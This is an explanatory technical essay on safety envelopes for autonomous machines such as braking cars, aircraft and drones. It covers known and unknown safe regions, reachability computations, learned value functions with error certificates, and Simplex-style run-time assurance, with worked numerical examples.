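# Safety envelopes for autonomous systems: known-safe, known-unsafe and unknown operating conditions

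## What a safety envelope is and how it divides the operating context

A safety envelope is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that an autonomous system is acceptably safe. An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts without waiting for a person, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a laboratory that runs its own experiments. Engineers have to support the envelope with tests and calculations during design. Software can then check the envelope's limits during operation, so that the machine slows down, stops or hands over control before crossing them.

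Nobody knows exactly where safe conditions end, so engineers draw the envelope smaller than the region that is actually safe. It is hard to decide how much smaller, because a tiny envelope is easy to defend but lets the machine do very little, while a large one may include conditions in which someone gets hurt.

### A car that brakes for itself

Automated emergency braking is a useful example because it does one thing and most new cars have it. In the United States, the 20 carmakers in a voluntary pledge now fit it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a report from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a paper on engineering systems that contain machine-learned parts, also uses it as a running example. In the paper's version, a learned perception component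 turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, with the position, outline and motion of each nearby car or cyclist. A decision component then assesses the situation and, if a crash is imminent, overrides the driver and brakes.

The *state* of this car is a short list of numbers that describe it at one instant, such as its speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead. Its *operating context* is everything around it that affects safety, including the wet road, the low sun and the cyclist on the right. A *scenario* describes how part of that context changes over time, such as when a van slows, a pedestrian steps out from behind it, and the van stops. A *hazard* is a behaviour or condition of the system that can lead to harm. Emergency braking has two obvious hazards. The car may brake too late, or it may brake hard unnecessarily with a lorry close behind. Making one less likely tends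 to make the other more likely.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which the developer designed the system. The term comes from the engineering body SAE. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes emergency braking from its levels of driving automation because emergency braking intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driving. Using the term ODD for an emergency brake therefore goes slightly beyond SAE's usage, but the concept still applies.

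### The safe set and the envelope inside it

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes take effect immediately. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *b* needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop. If the tyres and road actually allow braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 25 metres. The true safe set at this speed therefore contains every distance above 25 metres.

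The engineers do not know that the car's true deceleration is 8 metres per second squared. They know that tyres wear and roads get wet, so they assume 5, which gives a stopping distance of 40 metres, and they draw the envelope there. Every state inside the envelope is safe. The states between 25 and 40 metres are also safe, but the envelope leaves them out. A set that lies wholly inside the true safe set and may omit part of it is called an *under-approximation*. If the engineers had assumed 10, their envelope would have begun at 20 metres, and a car that started to brake at 22 metres would have hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

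If the envelope leaves out a safe state, the car becomes less useful because it brakes or slows when it doesn't need to. Including an unsafe state is dangerous, and the car gets no warning because the state still counts as inside the envelope. Rueß and Burton therefore define safety envelopes as under-approximations of the states, or scenarios, that are "sufficiently safe".

The usefulness at stake is called *permissiveness*, which is how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety constraints. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) show how much caution can reduce it. The safe following distance on an icy hill is far longer than on flat, dry pavement. A car that kept the icy-hill distance everywhere would be safe in both places, but they doubt that anyone would want to use it. For uncommon scenarios, they still recommend accepting less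 permissiveness than the ideal, because a crude, cautious limit is simpler and cheaper to design. They would spend the effort on the scenarios that matter most.

A smaller envelope is more cautious only if the system's response at the boundary is harmless, and hard braking is not. Rueß and Burton point out that a wrongful emergency stop can cause severe harm. If an envelope covers only the gap ahead and engineers shrink it far enough, the system will make needless stops in front of other traffic. Engineers can address this by including the vehicle behind in the state, so that a needless stop with a lorry close behind counts as leaving the envelope. This makes the envelope harder to compute, and engineers can no longer rely on the rule "when in doubt, brake".

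### Safe now is not enough

A safety envelope has to be a set of collision-free states that the system can stay in. The set of all collision-free states doesn't work as an envelope because it includes states from which a collision is certain. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, has not hit anything yet, but it will, however hard it brakes.

Rueß and Burton write this as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the envelope and EB is emergency braking. EB is a function that takes the car's present state to the state that braking produces. EB(S) is the set of all states that result when braking starts in S, and all of them must also lie in S. Because every braking step that starts in S ends in S, the car stays in S at every future step under emergency braking. Mathematicians call such a set an *invariant set*.

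In the braking example, let *h* be the distance to the obstacle minus the assumed stopping distance, so *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. Envelopes are often written as functions of this sort. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories that run their own experiments, uses one that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. While the car brakes at exactly the assumed rate, *d* shrinks as fast as the stopping distance does, and *h* stays constant. If the brakes are better than the engineers assumed (an actual rate of 8 against an assumed 5), *h* grows during the stop. If they are worse (an actual 8 against an assumed 10), *h* shrinks, and a car that began just inside the boundary leaves S even though it brakes correctly. The mistake about the brakes therefore makes EB(S) ⊆ S false.

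A safety envelope must lie inside the true safe set, and the system must be able to keep itself inside the envelope. Satisfying the formula is not enough, because the set of all possible states always satisfies it, and that set includes states in which the system has crashed.

Definitions also differ in which control actions the guarantee covers. *Safe-SDL* requires that the system remain within valid operation under all permissible control actions. The usual definition of an invariant set is weaker and requires only that, at each moment, some control action exists that keeps the system in the set. The weaker version is the natural one for emergency braking. Rueß and Burton's S includes states that the driver can no longer control but from which the braking system can still bring the car to a controllable state, or at least to a standstill. The envelope therefore depends on the car and its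 brakes, and the same stretch of road can lie inside one car's envelope and outside another's.

Rueß and Burton also split EB, so far treated as a single function from sensor to brake, into a perception component and a braking controller, which helps to locate failures. Engineers can work backwards from S to identify the set of pictures of the surroundings that would lead the controller to an action that leaves the car in S. Computer scientists call this set the controller's weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S). For every real situation in S, the perception component's output must fall within that set, but it need not be accurate in every detail. A component that places a cyclist half a metre too near still meets the requirement if the controller acts safely on that reading, while one that misses the cyclist altogether most likely does not.

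### Four regions, three of them usable

Whether a condition is safe is one question, and whether anybody has established it is another. Crossing the two gives four regions, a division that Rueß and Burton and Koopman and colleagues both take from SOTIF, the automotive standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the system. Imagine a braking system that can meet exactly 100 conditions, all equally likely:

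| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have assessed it | Known safe: 50 | Known unsafe: 10 |
| Nobody has assessed it | Unknown safe: 20 | Unknown unsafe: 20 |

The true safe set contains 70 conditions, and the envelope includes 50 of them. A car that operates only inside the envelope meets no unsafe conditions but cannot operate in the other 20 safe ones. If its maker lets it operate everywhere except in the 10 conditions known to be unsafe, the car gains those 20 safe conditions but also 20 unsafe ones. Of the 90 conditions it can then operate in, 20 are unsafe, or about 22 per cent.

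The maker cannot choose to gain only the safe ones. The table can show how the bottom row splits only because the example is invented. A system running on the road has no such table. It can at best recognise that a condition is one of the 50, one of the 10, or neither. It cannot tell the remaining 40 apart, so in practice it works with three regions: safe, unsafe and unknown.

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) describes a vehicle that moves through unmapped space and treats every part its sensors have not yet covered as potentially unsafe. An ordinary planner steers the vehicle unless it is in danger of leaving the space it has observed to be free, in which case a safety controller takes over. The vehicle stays out of unseen space, even though much of it is presumably empty floor, until its sensors have covered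 it. The safe set then grows.

Assessment moves conditions from unknown to known. If engineers test 10 of the 40 unknown conditions and half turn out safe, the counts become 55 known safe, 15 known unsafe and 30 unknown, but the system is still safe in 70 conditions and unsafe in 30. Redesign can change which conditions are safe. For example, better night-time sensors may make an unsafe condition safe, but someone still has to show that they did.

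A fatal crash recalled by Rueß and Burton illustrates the bottom right-hand corner. A car in autonomous mode ran into a white truck because of a rare combination of the truck's colour, its height, its angle to the car and the brightly lit sky behind it. The crash moved this combination from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe.

Rueß and Burton open their paper with Donald Rumsfeld's 2002 remark about known and unknown unknowns. His phrases do not quite match the table, because its bottom row includes both conditions that engineers have listed but not yet assessed, such as heavy snow, and conditions that nobody has thought of. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) uses "unknown scenarios" in this broad sense, for anything a vehicle has not been tested against, and expects vehicles to encounter them even in simple environments like motorways.

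The example is unrealistic in two ways. First, real conditions are not equally likely, so the count of 20 should be a probability. Twenty unsafe conditions that occur once a decade do not pose the same risk as 20 that occur every wet evening. Second, nobody can count the total number of real conditions, which is unknown for the same reason that the bottom row is.

### States, scenarios and the declared domain

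The braking envelope above was a set of system states, each a pair of speed and distance. The 100 conditions were closer to scenarios, such as rain at night, roadworks, or a pedestrian between parked vans. People use "safety envelope" for both, and Rueß and Burton's definition allows either. Software can check an envelope over states at every moment by comparing speed and distance with a formula. The maker, and perhaps the car, can use an envelope over scenarios to determine where that formula is reliable.

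The two depend on each other through quantities such as friction. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop, so the 40-metre boundary is far too short. An envelope over states is thus valid only for a stated range of scenarios. One feature of the context can also affect the system in several ways. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of moisture, which may reduce grip on the ground or blur a camera's view. Which of these effects matters depends on the tyres and the camera, so they advise engineers to add detail to the description of the context only when a safety analysis shows that it is needed.

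The ODD resembles an envelope over scenarios, and people often confuse them. A draft of the United Nations rules for automated driving, as the law firm Sidley summarises it, requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. But the developer only declares the ODD, and must still show that the system is safe throughout it. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins says the developer first sets the limits, for instance by excluding low sun that dazzles the cameras. The developer must then demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the limits, detects when they no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when that happens. If the demonstration fails, the developer tightens the limits and tries again.

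Not everyone distinguishes the terms. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of the ODD from the literature, ranging from everything a vehicle can meet on the road to the domain in which it can operate safely. They favour a definition that includes safe operation, but coined a different term for their own model because of the confusion. A strong argument for the narrower sense, in which the ODD is only a declaration, is that it makes failures easy to describe. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) discusses robotaxis that stopped in the road and on streetcar tracks while operating within their declared ODD. That description would contradict itself if "ODD" already meant "where the vehicle is safe".

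### Safe by which criterion

"Acceptably safe" has no meaning until somebody defines what is acceptable, and the criteria for emergency braking differ. According to IIHS, a system met the carmakers' pledge if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The federal standard due to follow requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The car that began braking at 22 metres lost nearly 30 mph before it struck the obstacle at 7 metres per second, which is a good result if the criterion is speed reduction but a failure if it is avoiding a crash.

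A stricter criterion shrinks the true safe set and the envelope with it, even if the car hasn't changed, and moves conditions into the known-unsafe region. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed postponing the federal standard for large carmakers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Many of those cars would have passed the pledge's tests comfortably. The regulator also asked for data on the opposite hazard, false-positive braking.

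The criteria for fully automated driving are broader and harder to turn into a boundary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the global rules a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Neither requirement gives a distance in metres, so engineers have to interpret them, and two competent engineers could define different envelopes.

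### What an envelope demands of its makers

Rueß and Burton ask engineers to construct an envelope, make it as large as a given amount of effort allows, and keep adapting it. Engineers construct it either by deduction from a safety analysis or by generalising from behaviour that has proved safe. Enlarging it means moving conditions into the top left-hand corner of the table. It needs adapting because operating contexts, hazards and society's idea of acceptable risk all change after the system goes into service. For highly autonomous systems, Rueß and Burton expect the machine to do some of this adaptation itself, possibly with a risk analysis that runs during operation.

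They wrote in 2022 that the field was far from meeting these demands. Engineers had "very little knowledge" of how to construct safety envelopes systematically, and they called parts of their own proposal sketchy and speculative. This assessment is fair for a car in city traffic, where no one can list everything the car may meet, but too pessimistic for the car and the stationary obstacle, where a simple physics equation gives the boundary once someone has specified a braking limit. Engineers also already had decades-old methods for computing safe sets for machines whose equations of motion they knew.

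## From flight tests to computed safe sets, 1940s to 2026

By the mid-1940s, long before anyone built a driverless car, aircraft engineers in Britain and the United States commonly used the term *flight envelope* for the range of conditions in which an aircraft can safely fly. The classic diagram plots *load factor*, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, against airspeed. Load factor is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a turn that makes everyone on board feel twice as heavy.

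The envelope's curved left edge marks where the wing stalls. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at speed *v* the wing can produce a load factor of at most (*v*/*v*ₛ)², where *v*ₛ is the stalling speed in level flight. The top edge is the structural load limit, and the right edge is the highest permitted speed. For a light aircraft that stalls at 50 knots and has a load limit of 3.8, the stall curve meets the limit at about 97 knots. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls too hard stalls the wing, and above it the same pull can overload the structure. Designers normally make the structure strong enough for 1.5 times the limit, here 5.7, so the envelope lies inside the region that the aircraft would survive.

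### Enlarging the envelope in flight

Engineers first calculate a new aircraft's envelope, and test pilots then check how much of it holds in flight. The pilots take the aircraft faster and higher in steps while engineers check its safety and performance, a process that NASA (2026) calls *envelope expansion*. NASA's X-59, an experimental jet designed to make a quiet thump instead of a sonic boom, is one example. In two flights in April 2026, it reached 43,000 feet and about Mach 0.95, just under the speed of sound, NASA reported. It went supersonic on June 5 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). A week later it reached its planned cruise of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026).

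NASA says much of the work after the X-59 reached its cruise point went into the rest of the envelope, including the "low and slow" end. On its 25th flight, in August, the aircraft flew at only Mach 1.2. By late October it had made more than 40 flights, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

Forty flights cannot cover every combination of speed, altitude and load, so the engineers rely on a model for the combinations in between. The X-59 team uses a "real-time digital twin", a simulation that runs during the flight and compares measurements with its predictions. NASA reports that the two agree closely on controllability, the forces that bend and twist the airframe, and how near the aircraft comes to instability. Envelope expansion thus tests the model as well as the aircraft, and agreement at one test point gives the team a reason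 to trust the prediction for the next.

Flight testing works because engineers know the physics of flight well, a handful of variables describe most of the danger, and a trained pilot can back off when something feels wrong. These conditions hold less well for a driverless car in town, where grip changes with the weather, every other road user adds variables, and there may be nobody at the wheel. When engineers cannot test every boundary, they can still try to calculate where it is.

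### Checking a set at its boundary

An envelope must be a set that the system can stay in, which sounds like a question about all future time. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed how to answer it by looking at a single instant. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate *x*′ = *f*(*x*), and let S be the set of states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. Under mild smoothness conditions, a system that starts in S stays in S forever exactly when

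∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 wherever *h*(*x*) = 0.

The gradient ∇*h* lists the rate at which *h* changes with each variable, so the product is the rate at which *h* changes as the system moves. The condition means that motion at the boundary never points outwards. Engineers can check this without simulating any trajectories.

The car from the previous section is at distance *d* from an obstacle and travelling at speed *v*, with *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If it brakes at a rate *a*, the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and *h* changes at the rate −*v* + *va*/*b*, or *v*(*a*/*b* − 1). Braking at exactly *b* keeps *h* constant, so a car on the boundary (*h* = 0) stays on it until it stops at the obstacle. If the car coasts (*a* = 0), *h* falls at the rate *v* and the car leaves the set.

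The set is thus a *controlled invariant set*, though it is not invariant for every driver. At every boundary state, at least one available action *u* satisfies ∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0. The set of all collision-free states does not meet this condition, because a moving car at *d* = 0 continues to reduce *d* however hard it brakes.

### The largest safe set

Many sets pass the test. The set of states in which the car is parked passes, but it is useless as an envelope because the car can never drive. Engineers want the largest set that passes, and one always exists. If the system can stay in A and can also stay in B, it can stay in their union by following A's strategy when it starts in A and B's strategy otherwise. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest.

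Mathematicians call it the *viability kernel*. Let K be the set of states that break no safety constraint at this moment. Then

Viab(K) = {*x* in K : some control keeps *x*(*t*) in K for all *t* ≥ 0}.

These are the states from which the system can stay in K forever. For the braking car, K is *d* ≥ 0 and the kernel is *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*. At 20 metres per second, the smallest *d* in the kernel is 25 metres if *b* is 8 metres per second squared and 50 metres if *b* is 4. The kernel is the previous section's true safe set, provided that the equations describe the real car.

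### Working backwards from failure

For most machines, nobody can work out the kernel by hand. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general way to compute it, or a closely related set, starting from the failures. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failure set contains every state in which they are closer than that, and the computation finds all the states from which they could enter it despite the best possible control. Analysts call these states the *backward reachable tube* if they count failure at any time up to some horizon, and the *backward reachable set* if they count it only at the final moment. Safety analysis needs the tube because a car could hit a pedestrian before the final moment and no longer be in a collision state when that moment comes.

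The method replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. Let *g*(*x*) be the present margin, positive when all is well and zero or negative in the failure set. The *value function* is the smallest margin that the system will ever have, if the controller does its best and disturbances do their worst:

*V*(*x*) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest *g*(*x*(*t*)) over time.

The safe set consists of the states where *V* is positive, with *V* = 0 as its boundary. The analysis is set up as a game in which disturbances, such as wind or another aircraft's manoeuvres, are an opponent who can react instantly to the controller's choice. Wind does not react to the controller, so a guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds against any wind within the same limits.

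In the braking example, *g* is the distance *d*, and its smallest value under full braking is *d* − *v*²/2*b*, so *V* is the same function as *h*. For a car 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, *V* is 5 if *b* is 8, which means the car stops with five metres to spare. If *b* is 4, *V* is −20.

The computer gets to *V* step by step. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the rule for a system without disturbances that moves in discrete steps:

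*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))},

where *h* is now the present margin and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the next state. A state is worth no more than its present margin, and no more than the best state it can move to. The computer starts with *V* equal to the present margin and applies the rule again and again. Low values spread outwards from the failure set, first to the states one step from disaster, then two, until nothing changes. In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation of the name. Its solution also supplies the controller, because the slope of *V* shows which action preserves the most margin.

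The time horizon has to be long enough to include the full stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and covers 16 metres in the first second. A computation with a one-second horizon would label a distance of 20 metres from an obstacle safe, although after that second the car would be four metres from the obstacle and still moving at 12 metres per second.

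### What uncertainty costs

Suppose the engineers know only that *b* lies between 4 and 8. They let the opponent in the game choose *b*, and it always chooses 4, the worst case for the car. The guaranteed envelope at 20 metres per second therefore begins at 50 metres, which excludes distances between 25 and 50 metres that would be safe if *b* were 8. Thirty metres from an obstacle, this envelope limits the car to about 15 metres per second (56 km/h), while a car known to have a *b* of 8 could travel at almost 22 (79 km/h).

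When engineers compute backwards from failure, they can make the unsafe set too large but must never make it too small. If the computed set contains every truly unsafe state, then every state outside it is safe. For any system, an over-approximation of the unsafe set therefore always gives an under-approximation of the safe set, which leaves out some safe states but includes no unsafe ones.

### The cost of many variables

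The standard way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over all possible states and store *V* at every point. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses such a grid as the reference for a problem in which one aircraft evades another. Three variables describe the relative position and heading, and each axis has 81 points. The table applies the same spacing to the braking car and the other systems in the study.

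| System | Variables | Grid points at 81 per axis |
|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 2 | 6,561 |
| Two aircraft, relative position and heading | 3 | 531,441 |
| Two aircraft, each with its own position and heading | 6 | 280 billion |
| Three vehicles avoiding one another | 9 | 150 million billion |
| One quadrotor drone | 13 | about 6 × 10²⁴ |

With 81 grid points per variable, each new variable multiplies the work by 81, so a computer 81 times as powerful can handle only one more. Storing the six-variable grid once, at eight bytes a point, takes more than two terabytes. Even for the quadrotor, a single small drone near one obstacle, describing position, orientation, velocity and rotation takes 13 numbers. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables, and *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability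 Analysis* (Alla, Dower and Liu, 2022) still gives four as typical for a standard computer.

Some problems have a structure that lets engineers use smaller grids. The six-variable aircraft problem reduces to the three-variable one because only the relative position matters for a collision. Chen and Tomlin showed that when a system consists of parts that do not influence one another, engineers can solve each part on its own grid and reconstruct the full answer exactly. Two three-variable grids hold about a million points in total, compared with 280 billion for the combined grid, but most machines cannot be divided into independent parts.

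### Simpler shapes and exact formulas

Engineers can also avoid the grid by restricting the shape of the set. *Sum-of-squares* methods suit machines whose equations are polynomials. The engineer picks a polynomial *h* with unknown coefficients, and a solver searches for values that satisfy a condition like Nagumo's. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but easy once it is written as a sum of squares, as in *x*² − 2*xy* + 2*y*² = (*x* − *y*)² + *y*². For a polynomial of degree 4 in 13 variables, the solver works with a matrix of 105 rows and columns instead of 10²⁴ grid points. However, a smooth polynomial of low degree may fit a jagged safe set badly and leave out much of it.

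*Zonotopes* are shapes built from a centre point and a list of line segments, such as a hexagon or a box. The computer usually follows the whole shape forward through time to find every state the machine might reach. Linear motion turns each segment into another segment, so this takes little computation even with many variables. When the motion is not linear, the software has to enlarge the shape to cover the error. If the enlarged shape misses an obstacle, the real machine does too, but over a long horizon the shape can grow until it overlaps every obstacle. Bansal and colleagues list several tools that make this forward check and describe the field as a set of trade-offs between speed, generality and the shapes a method can represent.

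Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, went after an exact formula instead. An engineer gives their software the equations of motion, the available actions and the safety requirement, and leaves blank the conditions under which each action is allowed. The software fills in the blanks. Its train example has to stop before a point *e* on the track. With the train at position *p* and maximum braking *B*, the software derived

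*e* − *p* > *v*²/2*B*,

which is the braking envelope again. It also derived when the train may accelerate at a rate *A*, given that the controller might not get another turn for a time *T*:

*e* − *p* > *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B*.

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the last is the stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second, with *A* = 2, *B* = 8 and half a second between decisions, the vehicle needs about 38 metres ahead of it to be allowed to accelerate. With 25 to 38 metres, it can still stop, but only if it starts braking immediately.

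Kabra and colleagues point out that the difficulty is finding a large envelope, because an empty set is always a valid answer. Their software first computes the states from which one action, repeated forever, keeps the system safe. It then adds the states from which one switch of action is enough, then two, and so on. For the train, braking forever is already the best strategy. A robot in an L-shaped corridor needs one switch, to turn the corner, and a power station that must both store and deliver energy needs two.

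The software solved eight such problems in 14 to 49 seconds each on a laptop, and a separate theorem prover confirmed all eight answers. Six of the answers are also the largest possible envelopes. The formulas hold for every value of *A*, *B* and *T*, whereas a grid would need a new computation for each set of brakes. But the algebra needed to derive them grows even faster with problem size than a grid does (doubly exponentially, in the worst case), and all eight problems are small.

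### Learned value functions and their certificates

Since about 2021, much of the work on handling more variables has used neural networks. A network takes a state and returns an estimate of *V*, which removes the need to store a grid. DeepReach, the best-known method, trains the network until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. But *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that approximation errors can let unsafe states into the learned safe set, which is then no longer an under-approximation.

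One remedy is to prove a limit on the error. If the network's value is never more than ε away from the true one, every state with a learned value above ε is safe. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) used an automated reasoning tool to search the whole range of states for any point where the network breaks the equation by too much. When the tool found one, they trained the network further around that point and searched again.

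Their worked example has two variables, position and velocity, with the same equations of motion as the braking car, and a network of only 16 neurons. The tool certified an error of 0.30 after 1,367 seconds. It rejected 0.27 within 22 seconds but, after the network was retrained, accepted it in another 2,735 seconds. It then accepted 0.243 in 5,537 seconds, and the next target failed. An error of 0.243 is large for a function whose lowest value on the starting set is −0.5, and the checks took nearly three hours in total for a problem that a grid of a few thousand points handles easily. The method does prove its error bounds, but so far it has not scaled to the larger problems that were the reason for using a network.

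In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) used a method that handles many variables but gives only a statistical guarantee. They trained a value function for a 13-variable quadrotor in about an hour, compared with four and six hours for two earlier methods, although they credit most of the speed-up to their programming framework. They also ran tests with 40 and 80 variables, on a system whose structure was simple enough that they knew the correct answer.

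Their certificate covers a set of states in which at most 1 per cent lead to failure, with a one in ten billion chance that the certificate is wrong. For the quadrotor, this set fills 3.65 per cent of the state space. The share is small partly because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most randomly chosen states, and the two earlier methods could not certify any states. In another test, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck. The certificate covered all the starting states of interest, and 286 of 100,000 simulated runs still failed, or about 0.3 per cent, which is within the permitted 1 per cent. Such a set is not an under-approximation in the strict sense. Whether it is an acceptable envelope depends on how often the machine will meet the states that lead to failure and how serious a failure would be.

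DeepReach's training penalises overestimates and underestimates of a state's value equally, although only overestimates put unsafe states into the envelope. Givens and colleagues developed ConDR, a training method that pushes the network's estimate below the true value by a margin ε. They prove that an exact solution of their modified equation would give a safe set inside the true one, though a trained network only approximates that solution. On the two aircraft problems, the learned value was at or below the true value at 96 and 99 per cent of states, compared with roughly half for the earlier methods.

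They then used each network to override a simple controller whenever *V* fell to zero (see the next section). Starting from states that the grid had confirmed as safe, the three-variable aircraft collided in 17.8 per cent of runs without the override, 4.6 per cent with DeepReach and none with ConDR. In six variables, against a stronger opponent, the rates were 16.0, 9.8 and 7.8 per cent. All these starting states were safe under perfect control, so even the override with the 7.8 per cent collision rate fell far short of guaranteeing safety.

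When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training that stops the network from being too cautious, it classified every state as unsafe. In the three-variable test, the aircraft then collided in 34.8 per cent of runs, about twice as often as with no override, even though the envelope was nominally as cautious as possible. This was probably because the network was now steering all the time, using the slope of a value function that no longer distinguished good states from bad.

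### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees, including the fully proved ones, concern a set of equations. Suppose the car with the 50-metre envelope meets the ice from the previous section, where *b* is only 2. Travelling at 20 metres per second, it starts to brake 50 metres from the obstacle, as the envelope requires, and still hits it at 14 metres per second, about 51 km/h. The calculation was correct, but the real value of *b* lay outside the range that the engineers had given to their imaginary opponent.

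The model can also omit a variable. The braking formula assumes that the brakes take effect instantly. With a delay of half a second, the same car on a road that allows braking at 4 metres per second squared travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. The formula would have predicted a stop in time for any *b* between 4 and 8.

Aviation still has this problem after decades of flight testing. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes the limits people assume from the physical boundary, which it, unlike Rueß and Burton, calls the safety envelope. A procedure may limit taxiing to 30 knots when leaving the runway, but the pilot may lose directional control at 20 knots on ice and only at 45 on a dry, gently curving exit. The 30-knot limit is therefore too high on the ice and stricter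 than necessary on the dry exit. The foundation also describes take-off assumptions that leave a buffer at one airport but fail at another when every condition is at its limit. Routine operations may not reveal the problem, because most runways meet the assumptions on most days.

Engineers can build some tolerance for model error into the computation. Givens and colleagues prove that their margin ε also covers such errors, as long as they change the rates in the equation by no more than ε. To test this, they made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates held steady until the error was about as large as the margin, then rose. A margin of 0.02, for example, covered speed errors of about 2 per cent. Larger margins tolerated larger errors but made the learned unsafe set less accurate. A network trained with no margin failed almost as quickly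 as DeepReach.

Feng and colleagues tried the same idea on a physical model car. They trained against artificial disturbances such as sideways drift and weakened controls, then ran the car on a track it had never seen, with a delay of about 50 milliseconds in the control loop. It completed ten laps without a collision, while the unprotected controller had three collisions in its first lap. Ten laps at walking pace are a modest test, but they exposed the car to real errors that were not in the equations.

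A margin helps only if it is at least as large as the error, and the engineers have to choose it before they know the error's size. They could extend the range for *b* down to 2 to cover ice, but the car would then have to keep its icy-road distance on dry roads too. It could travel at no more than 11 metres per second when it was 30 metres behind a stationary queue.

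## Keeping an untrusted controller inside the envelope, 1998 to 2026

Once engineers have computed an envelope, they must keep the machine inside it, which is difficult when the main controller is a neural network or other software too complex to verify. *Run-time assurance* lets engineers use such a controller without verifying it. They place a small, verified piece of software between the controller and the machine, and this software replaces any command that would take the machine out of the envelope. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can then change the main controller without repeating the safety proof. The main controller can also be a human pilot.

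### How Simplex works

The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the late 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A verified *decision module* chooses between it and a *fallback controller* that is simple enough to verify. The module relies on a set of *recoverable states*, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as safe states from which the fallback keeps the system in recoverable states forever. These states therefore form an envelope that is invariant under the fallback.

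In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the software repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the module passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the module discards the command and uses the fallback's.

The module passes a command only if the next state is recoverable. When it rejects one, the fallback can safely take over, because the module checked in the previous cycle that the current state would be recoverable. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set, provided that it started there and the model is accurate.

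If the braking car from the earlier example has a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a distance of at least *v*²/10 is recoverable. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 43 metres from a stationary obstacle. The module checks ten times a second, and a faulty main controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The first command would leave the car 40.99 metres away at 20.2 metres per second, and the fallback could stop it from there in 40.80 metres, so the module accepts the command. Repeating it would leave 38.96 metres when the fallback needed 41.62, so the module brakes instead, and the car stops 19 centimetres short of the obstacle. A module that checked only the present state would have accepted the second command too, because the car was still inside the envelope.

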